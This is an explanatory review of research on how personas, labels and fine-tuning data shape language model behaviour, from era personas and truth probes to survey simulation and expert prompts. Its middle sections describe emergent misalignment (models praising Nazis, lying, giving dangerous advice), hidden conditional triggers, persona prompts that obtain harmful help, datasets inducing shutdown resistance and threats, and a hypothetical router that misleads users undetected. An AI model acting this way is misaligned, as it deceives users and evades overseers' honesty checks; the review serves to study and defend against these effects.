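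The 41% to 89% range covers answers that models gave as the scholar. The 14% is the share of claims that fine-tuned models still defended after a challenge. Agreeing that the Sun goes round the Earth takes less commitment than defending the claim against an objection, so the same model could easily produce both results.

The probe results are also closer to each other than the two descriptions suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas consistently favoured the era's falsehoods across all methods. They call the effect small because the falsehoods stayed well below the range of true statements. On Llama, after persona fine-tuning, the era's falsehoods scored 0.43 on the probe, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true both then and now. A modest rise like this could be described either as the probe following the persona or as a truth representation that barely moved.

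The choice of persona may explain some of the remaining difference. A scholar of 1500 held many beliefs about the heavens, the body and the natural world that are now plainly wrong, while Sturgeon and colleagues averaged over figures as recent as Nixon, whose effect was among the smallest in Llama. Ghosh's models also had to give a verdict, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings from statements that called for no answer. Where the statement appeared matters less, since they got much the same results when they placed it in the model's own turn.

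Ghosh's removal experiment fits the idea that role play is shallow. A model that answers as a scholar without using its truth direction could keep its modern knowledge and produce the scholar's answer some other way. It might use the separate direction that Sturgeon and colleagues found for what people in an era would accept, although finding a direction with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

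But the same experiment weakens Sturgeon and colleagues' method. If the truth direction has little influence on in-character answers, a small lift is poor evidence that the model still represents its false answers as false. Likewise, a large lift after emergent misalignment doesn't establish that altered beliefs cause the harmful answers.

### Belief or plausibility

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may learn to detect truth, or it may detect something that usually goes with truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. "Paris is the capital of France", for example, is both true and likely to appear. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use "belief" only as shorthand for their probe readings and behavioural tests.

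The difference matters most when a persona is present. Under the mixture formula, a prompt that suggests Victorian England gives more weight to Victorian sources, where a sentence about the aether is more likely than one about the Sun orbiting the Earth. A probe that measured likelihood would therefore show falsehoods that Victorians accepted gaining over ones they rejected, even if the model's beliefs hadn't changed. It would also show part of that gain when the prompt contained facts about the wrong people from the past, as happened in Llama.

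There is some evidence against this explanation. Without a persona, the probe gave almost the same raw score to falsehoods the era accepted (−1.10) and falsehoods it rejected (−0.97). If the probe measured only how familiar a claim is, the accepted falsehoods should have scored higher, because people once taught them as fact. So general familiarity isn't enough to explain the readings, though likelihood in a particular context still could be, because the persona changes the context.

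Behavioural tests can't fully settle the question either. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that a language model can base its response on everything in the prompt and on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can reveal what the model "really thinks" independently of the context. Economists have raised a similar problem with experiments on people, whose answers may reflect what they infer from how a question is asked. For example, telling a model "Many experts disagree" is meant to test how firmly it holds a claim, but also gives it a reason to revise the claim.

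Researchers can test the detectors on models whose hidden beliefs they have established by other means. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to assert the opposite of what they believed, and checked the belief in each model's written reasoning and on new tasks. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning was right 82% of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. That score was partly due to the researchers selecting for beliefs that show up in such reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

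## What do these effects show about how models represent characters?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves. It can explain the results on biographical facts and bird names because it treats text as evidence about who is speaking.

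This account explains many effects of labels, but two competing accounts predict some results better. One is based on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, and the other on directions in the model's activations.

### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues predict that training a model on a prompt and its answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

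Their main case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On the persona selection account, somebody who puts security flaws into a stranger's program without mentioning them is more likely to be malicious than to be a good assistant, so training on such code makes the model treat the Assistant as malicious, and the malice then appears in other conversations.

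This could take little evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the Assistant is a saboteur. A saboteur would write flawed code half the time and a good assistant once in a thousand times, so each example of flawed code multiplies the odds by 500. The probability of a saboteur is about 5% after one example and 96% after two. Now suppose the user asks for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, and both characters would write it 90% of the time. In that case, the examples don't change the odds.

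Fine-tuning adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't follow this calculation exactly. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support equating fine-tuning with conditioning.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting puts the second half of that example into practice. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. The request labels how the answer came about without changing the answer. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

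In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both everywhere. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" above every example. When tested without that line, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

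They also put a line calling the model a malicious, evil assistant above three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of ways to cheat on tasks, and one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The line greatly reduced misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

Whether a prompt works as an inoculation depends on the meaning of its words. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors didn't. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model to use capitals under the name Alice and Spanish under the name Bob. A prompt that relied on such a link between a name and a behaviour worked only after this training.

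The persona selection model predicts these results, because a request for bad code changes what the code implies about its author. But Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require a character. If the label already makes the behaviour likely, the examples are less surprising, so training has less error to correct and puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This explains the Spanish and the capitals more naturally, since neither reveals much about a person. The unpopular tastes also fit the persona account poorly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in them, but few people would have expected a liking for bad recorder music to imply malice.

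### When the bad behaviour comes back

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour entirely. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. The inoculated models behaved well on standard questions, but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt or harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own outputs, or on answers with written reasoning, generally reduced the problem without eliminating it.

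Mixing in good data had a similar result. When as much as 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues added a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string, a format like that of the insecure code, the rate rose to 25.0%. Even with only 20% insecure code in the training data, it reached 22.3%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates.

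They conclude that models learn "conditional personas" that depend on apparently trivial cues. The mixture formula allows for this, because the weight on each speaker depends on the whole context. But if the model were reasoning only about the speaker's character, a prompt with the opposite meaning should make a malicious speaker less likely. The prompt's resemblance to the training prompt better explains the effect.

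### Finding characters in the activations

The persona selection model also implies that a model should represent the Assistant with the same internal machinery it uses for other characters. Marks and colleagues cite studies using sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into separate features. Some features are active on pretraining text in which people are sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. Adding one of these features to the activations makes the Assistant behave the same way.

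In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a related feature in GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. It became more active after fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can draw on a character type the model had already learned.

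Persona vectors are a simpler way to find a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers calculate one from two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a trait's vector to its activations as it writes. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues extracted such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that steering with these vectors produced the traits, and that system prompts, in-context examples and training data could all move a model in either direction along them. This supports the idea that a label in a prompt and an example in training affect a model in similar ways.

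### The Assistant axis

To compare the Assistant with other characters, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how similar they were to the Assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over the other roles.

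Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another persona. When a system prompt told Qwen it was an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose, so the end of the axis farthest from the Assistant doesn't correspond to any one ordinary person.

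Without steering, prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful help succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, and the models often gave a harmless suggestion instead of refusing.

The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer their base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The persona selection model, in which post-training builds the Assistant from characters the base model already has, predicts this result.

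A model can move along the axis without any instruction to play a role. Simulated conversations about coding kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The position depended mostly on the latest user message. To stop such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the activations' component along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

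Here h is the activations and v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 10, the formula raises a component of 7 by 3 and leaves a component of 12 unchanged. Applying the formula reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

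The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, not how harmful it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Marks and colleagues say that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the internal evidence seem to support their account more than it does. Some features also appear only after post-training, though they made up less than 1% of the total in one study.

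### Resemblance to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary learning from data and doesn't require an evil character. On their account, fine-tuning changes a model's answer to a new prompt more when that prompt is more like the training prompts. To measure this similarity, they recorded a model's activations on the training prompts and the new prompts before the harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers to 822 new prompts were.

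Prompts that had been closer to the training data produced more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This average may overstate the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. They did, however, find the pattern at many layers.

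Format also mattered. Turning advice into code, or code into advice, without changing the content made the training data about half as effective at causing misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity. A difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

Li and colleagues then tested the persona explanation directly by comparing, on four models, fine-tuning on insecure code with a system prompt telling the model to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the evil prompt, and they conclude that fine-tuning doesn't install a general evil persona. One model, Olmo, was an exception, with a correlation of about −0.65 in both cases. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, whereas insecure code is evidence about a speaker in one kind of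 conversation. The experiment is therefore evidence against a character who is equally evil everywhere, but the persona selection model doesn't require such a character.

Another of their results is harder to explain with a single villainous character. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction associated with insecure code from its activations. If both datasets had brought out the same character, misalignment should have fallen, but it rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The persona selection model can explain this if there are two characters, perhaps a saboteur and a quack. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviours separately, also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in what they do wrong. Several characters would explain this, but differences in the training data would too.

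This account predicts conditional misalignment, including with triggers that have the opposite meaning. It explains the placebo result in Tan and colleagues' experiment less well. Any prompt that is present in training and absent afterwards makes the two situations less alike, so the placebo should have provided some protection. Activations may reflect a prompt's meaning as well as its wording, but somebody would have to measure the distances to show that this explains the result. Distance also doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads to praise for Nazis instead of, for example, bad spelling.

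### Directions without a character

The other rival concerns the geometry of model internals. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) treats a system prompt s as one vector, φ(s), and a user prompt p with its response r as another, ψ(p, r). Their product approximates how likely the response is under that system prompt:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

A training example can therefore point slightly towards a system prompt that never appears in the data. To find such examples, Aden-Ali and colleagues calculate a score for each response:

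score = log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p)

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples can produce the behaviour that s specifies. One model fine-tuned this way answered in Spanish, although its fine-tuning data contained no Spanish.

By Bayes' rule, this score is also roughly how much the response raises the log probability that s was in use. Suppose each response is only 10% more likely with the system prompt than without it. A reader wouldn't notice the difference in any single response, but if the responses are independent, a hundred together are about 14,000 times as likely with the prompt as without it. The geometric and persona accounts both use this arithmetic but differ on whether the direction has to correspond to a character.

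*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can acquire a preference from text that doesn't mention it. The researchers used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved cats, for example, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the numbers. The copy often acquired the preference. The system prompt had shifted the first model's activations in one direction, and fine-tuning shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the prompt's vector to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned had no effect, and fine-tuning on the numbers didn't pass on the preference either. When the researchers steered the first model with a random vector, the copy learned that vector too.

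The geometric account predicts these results, while the persona selection model is at most compatible with them, because nothing about an author is recognisable from a list of numbers. But the geometric account doesn't explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis. The persona account suggests this happens because the model learned from text by people, in whom some traits go together. The effect that Blank and colleagues studied also passed reliably only between copies of the same model, and only with a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

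### From economics to politics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, that fine-tuning a model on answers about economics changed the views it expressed on unrelated subjects. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-wing, a left-wing and a balanced answer to each. The answers were in academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then had a language model rate its answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale one unit wide. They repeated the experiment with material that a company might use.

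| Training data | Average shift (negative is to the right) |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | +0.152 |

The shift extended to everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but barely affected neutral questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. It was smaller on Google's Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 for the right-leaning economics and +0.09 for the left-leaning economics.

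The persona selection model predicts the direction of these changes, because an economist who favours free markets is more likely than average to hold other right-wing views. It also fits the results from a model that Graham and colleagues trained to sound like a classical music snob. That model's views moved right on transgender people and left on the environment, which is an odd combination for an ideology but one that a particular professor could believably hold.

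Other results look less like the effect of a character. Right-trained models were more likely to choose the right-hand option in questions about physical directions, choosing starboard over port about 60% of the time, compared with 47% before training. There is no known link between conservative economic views and a preference for starboard, so an association between words is a better explanation, and Graham and colleagues suggest something similar. Training on right-leaning economics also made the models' answers to leading questions from the far left more extreme, raising their score from 0.11 to 0.31. Some of the change may therefore be a greater tendency to go along with the user.

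Graham and colleagues also put sample questions and answers into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. On other subjects, these shifted the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but much less. They used only five samples, while fine-tuning went through all 200 examples four times. Given the S-shaped curves for biographical facts, five may have been too few. In slides on the work, Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

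### Can anyone predict the side effects?

A good account of how models represent characters should predict what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it. Until recently, researchers had only dozens of known examples to test this on, which they had found by accident or built by hand. Ye and colleagues automated the search, which produced the nineteenth-century datasets and datasets for seven other behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 passed a second check by a stronger judge. After training on one set of everyday questions, for example, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

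The effects were often weak, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets also raised the behaviour in all five other models they tried, which suggests that most of the effects depend on the content of the data. By contrast, the effects of the numbers that Blank and colleagues used were mostly specific to one model.

Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine learning researchers to read datasets from a sample of 64 and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Because most datasets caused several, a random guess was right 50% of the time. The 21 researchers were right in 63% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%.

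Those scores make prediction look easier than it was. Resisting shutdown was a side effect of 67% of the datasets, so anybody who gave that answer every time would have done about as well as the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the behaviour the dataset was meant to cause. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The model evidently found something in the data that most experts missed.

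The test doesn't show which theory is best, because nobody used a theory to make predictions. Ye and colleagues leave that to future work. In a fair comparison, one group would ask what sort of person wrote the answers, while others would calculate distances or scores from the model's activations. The search provides a small hint, because methods based on subliminal learning, the transmission of a trait through unrelated data, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method produced one dataset per behaviour, and only four of the eight passed the second check, but they had designed the method mainly for a different type of training data.

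### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Even if the persona selection model is right about characters, something outside them might influence what a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and don't choose between them:

- On the **shoggoth** view, named after a fictional monster, the language model has goals of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the **operating system** view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
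- On the **router** view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, and its choices can serve an end that no character has.
- On the **actor** view, another humanlike character is playing the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully.
- On the **narrative** view, the model simulates a whole story, in which a helpful Assistant might later become corrupt because the plot calls for it.

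The router, which selects the character that speaks, matters most for labels. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can speak as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. In their example, developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching to Bob would mislead users although neither character is dishonest, so testing each character's honesty would not reveal the problem. The conditional personas in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments could come from such a mechanism or equally from ordinary prediction based on context.

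One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can influence text that isn't in its voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a probability problem, which it likes, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. Claude completed the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, Claude favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

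A pure simulator of text shouldn't favour either outcome of the coin flip. On the shoggoth view, the language model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the model's other writing, and on the narrative view, the model has learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment strongly favours any of these explanations. They expect that much more post-training would give goals outside any persona more opportunity to develop, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

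## Does naming a person, group or expert make the answers more accurate?

Naming a group can bring a model's average answer closer to that group's, but it helps much less to predict what a particular member will say. Naming an expert makes answers more detailed and professional, but usually has little effect on their factual accuracy.

The meaning of accuracy depends on whom the model is simulating. A simulated survey respondent should answer as the real person would, including any mistakes, while a simulated doctor should give correct answers.

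### Standing in for survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so social scientists hoped that language models could replace some respondents. *Out of One, Many* (2022) proposed studying the models as "effective proxies for specific human sub-populations". A researcher would describe a person in the prompt, ask the survey question, repeat this with many descriptions, and treat the answers as a sample.

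In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ChatGPT was given different personas and asked to rate how warmly each would feel towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a large US survey. But the ratings varied less than real people's, and regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one thing about a respondent predicts another, often differed significantly from those in the real data.

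The lack of variety also appears in tasks that don't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that start with a given letter. Many of the models produced a plausible number of words on average, but no model or combination of models captured the full range of human performance. One likely reason is that all the participants simulated by one model share the same knowledge.

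A simulation can match a group's overall opinion while often getting individual members wrong. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model matches that share by answering yes for 60 of 100 simulated members. If nothing in the prompt indicates who the supporters are, the model assigns the yes answers at random, and on average only 52% of its answers match those of the real members (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Answering yes every time would match 60% of the members but make the group look unanimous.

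If the model draws each answer separately from the group's rates, it also loses the relationships between answers. For example, if real supporters of the policy tend to support a second one, the model will get both averages right but miss that correlation. This could be why ChatGPT's averages looked sound but its regression coefficients didn't.

### Do longer descriptions help?

One possible remedy is to describe people in more detail. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas based on real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. The model then used these personas to simulate demographic groups in five survey datasets. The table compares some of the results with those from much simpler labels. Each number is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated group to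 match the real one, so lower is better.

| Prompt | General Social Survey | OpinionQA, wave 26 | OpinionQA, wave 29 | SocSci210, MP3DR | SocSci210, NJ5DX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 |
| Country only | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.204 |
| One attribute, such as "You are Male" | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 |
| Persona from shopping history | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
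| Persona from film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 |

The one-attribute label improved the match in four of the five datasets, but naming only the country produced at least half of that improvement each time. The country label is the same for every group, so it can't help the model tell groups apart. Some of the benefit may come from getting the model to answer as an ordinary person instead of as the Assistant.

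The longer personas rarely did better than the single attribute. Lee and colleagues mainly blame wrong assignments. The model had to guess each person's age, sex and politics from things like film reviews, and it put many personas in the wrong group. The match improved substantially when the researchers assigned personas using people's actual demographics. Personas based on some answers to a survey also predicted the remaining answers better as more known answers were included. More detail seems to help when it concerns the right people and a related subject.

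### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured what a single attribute does to a model's answers. They gave the model a short description of a person and a choice between two answers, A and B, then changed one attribute in the description. The persona effect is the resulting change in log odds:

effect = log odds of A with the first description − log odds of A with the second

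Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A is to leave a secure job and start a business. The model gives A a probability of 70% when the person described enjoys risk and 30% when the person avoids it. The log odds are 0.85 and −0.85, so the persona effect is 1.7.

The researchers measured such effects for 57 attributes, including demographics, values and daily habits, in seven base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a post-trained version of each. They wanted to know whether a simple rule could predict the effects after post-training from the effects before it. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A more detailed rule has a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question.

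Post-training changed the effects of some personas more than others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. Using separate multipliers for the effects predicted OLMo-3's answers to new questions better than using a common one, though the typical error fell only from 1.05 to 1.01 on the log-odds scale. The improvement was also statistically reliable in Qwen2.5, but not in the other five model pairs.

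### Reusing measurements

Repeating these measurements for every new model takes a lot of resources, so Zhou and colleagues tried reusing the pattern of separate multipliers from one pair for another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 such transfers, the reused pattern predicted worse than one common multiplier, and in 29 of them the difference was statistically significant. A more flexible version, which could give less weight to the reused pattern, avoided the significant losses but brought no significant improvement.

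This result concerns how post-training changes persona effects. The effects themselves are partly related across models. Predicting one model's effects directly from another's typically removed 47% of the squared error left by predicting no effect. Scaling the effects found in a model's own base version removed 62% to 79%.

Rewording the prompt also made the reused multipliers less accurate. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better, and in three of those pairs the reused pattern did worse than a common multiplier. Changing only the sample questions and answers in the prompt reduced accuracy less, and the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs.

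Zhou and colleagues also inserted single traits into a full profile of a person. In base models, a trait had only 2% to 10% as much effect there as it had by itself. The mixture formula would predict some shrinkage because a long profile already narrows down who is speaking, but the trait's position or the length of the prompt could also be responsible. Whatever the cause, a trait's effect in a one-line description is weak evidence of its effect in a page-long biography.

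### Strong responses and poor predictions

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways to choose a model, by how much its answers change with the persona and by how well they fit human answers in US surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas fit the human answers less well. That version was always the post-trained one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of responsiveness from other effects of post-training.

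Much of the problem was overconfidence, which is easy to correct. The researchers divided each model's log odds by a constant chosen to fit human answers, and this removed nearly all of the extra error. For example, suppose a model gives a 99% probability that a member of one group will agree with a statement and a 90% probability for a member of another group. The log odds are 4.6 and 2.2. Dividing both by 10 gives probabilities of 61% and 55%, which are far more typical of a real survey.

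But dividing by a constant can't change which group comes out higher. On a separate set of survey questions, the models correctly identified which group was higher only 57% to 70% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction of the difference 95% of the time, so the differences were clear enough to detect. A model can therefore produce plausible averages and still be unreliable about which group is more in favour of something.

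### Predicting a particular person

Giving models facts about a participant barely helped them predict that person's responses in the Psych-201 transcripts of psychology experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports changes of between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model, in data from 208,021 participants. The facts didn't help even in developmental experiments, where age does affect behaviour.

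The choice of model mattered more. Base models predicted people's behaviour better than models trained to follow instructions did, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that post-training rewards correct answers even where people tend to make mistakes. Training on human behaviour helped most. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't seen.

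*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) got more encouraging results with much richer information. The study covered 14 historical autobiographers, including Saint Augustine, the nurse Mary Seacole and the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi. Gulaya's software turned half of each book into a profile of about 5,000 words describing how the person reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the other half, and a panel of language models graded the predictions from 1 to 5 against what the person had written.

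The right profile raised the average score by 0.35 points, while a deliberately mismatched one lowered it by 0.25. The benefit was largest for the nine people the model had the least information about, whose scores rose by 0.89 points with the profile and a list of facts from the book. They also started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve.

Part of the gain doesn't depend on who the profile describes, since the profile of a different, randomly chosen person still raised scores by 0.15 points, nearly half as much as the right one. Some of the gain may also come from the model being more willing to guess. The grading scale gives 1 point for declining to answer and 2 for a wrong prediction about the right person, and the share of answers in which the model hedged or declined fell from 41.2% to 0.4% when it had the profile and the facts.

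The two experiments are compatible, partly because half an autobiography reveals far more about how someone thinks than their age and nationality do. Gulaya also compared the profile with having no information about the person, whereas a transcript of a psychology experiment already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may predict the next one better than any demographic fact.

### "You are an expert"

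Prompt-writing guides have recommended phrases like "Act as a doctor" since 2023. The mixture formula suggests that if experts write more accurately than other people, a label that gives their writing more weight should make answers more accurate. Similarly, a trivia site's address raised the test scores of a model trained with such labels. But post-training already pushes the Assistant towards correct answers, so an expert label may add little.

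*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) gave early support for the idea that naming an expert improves accuracy. On a reasoning task, models impersonating an expert in the subject did better than models impersonating an expert in something else. In another task, a model described birds better as a bird expert than as a car expert. However, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the experiment lacked a version with no persona, so the results don't show whether the right label helped or the wrong one did harm.

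Luz de Araujo and colleagues added that comparison and tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert labels either helped or had no significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of label. A general label such as "You are an expert in math" brought no significant gain on average. Labels tailored to each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", brought a significant gain, but making a label one step more specialised added only 0.8 percentage points.

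Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than expertise raised it. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual effect, because the researchers reported the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Names and colours still lowered accuracy significantly on average.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert labels can lower accuracy too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. Longer descriptions helped more on tasks that depend on format or caution. On one test, a detailed "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona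 shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this directly.

The best results for expert labels come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with a request to think step by step. Across 20 models and seven tests, this combination beat the better of two prompts without a role in about two thirds of cases.

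But Khan and colleagues report only the best role and wording for each model and test. For most of the open models, this is the best of six versions, made from two roles and three placements in the prompt. If all eight scores, these six and two without a role, differed only by chance, one of the six would still be the highest three quarters of the time. Winning two thirds of the comparisons is therefore no evidence that expert roles help.

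The largest gains are too big to be chance, but they may not come from better reasoning. On algebra problems with five possible answers, the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% without a role to 67% with one. The 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B got 52% without a role. The scoring software took the first suitable letter in the output as the answer, so the role may have changed how the model laid out its answers rather than how well it solved the problems. On the same test, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.5% in the role of a politician, slightly more than the 78.7% in its best expert role.

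### The right expert for the wrong patient

An expert label can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models to read descriptions of patients and decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised its accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points, but often lowered its accuracy on routine cases by about 10 points.

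A general shift towards "emergency" could produce both results without any improvement in medical judgment. Suppose a label adds 1.4 to the log odds that a model gives to "emergency". The probability of that answer then rises from 40% to 73%, whatever is wrong with the patient. This corrects the answer if the patient is having a stroke but makes it wrong if the patient has a minor complaint. An emergency physician mostly sees people who are seriously ill, so the label plausibly implies that this patient is too.

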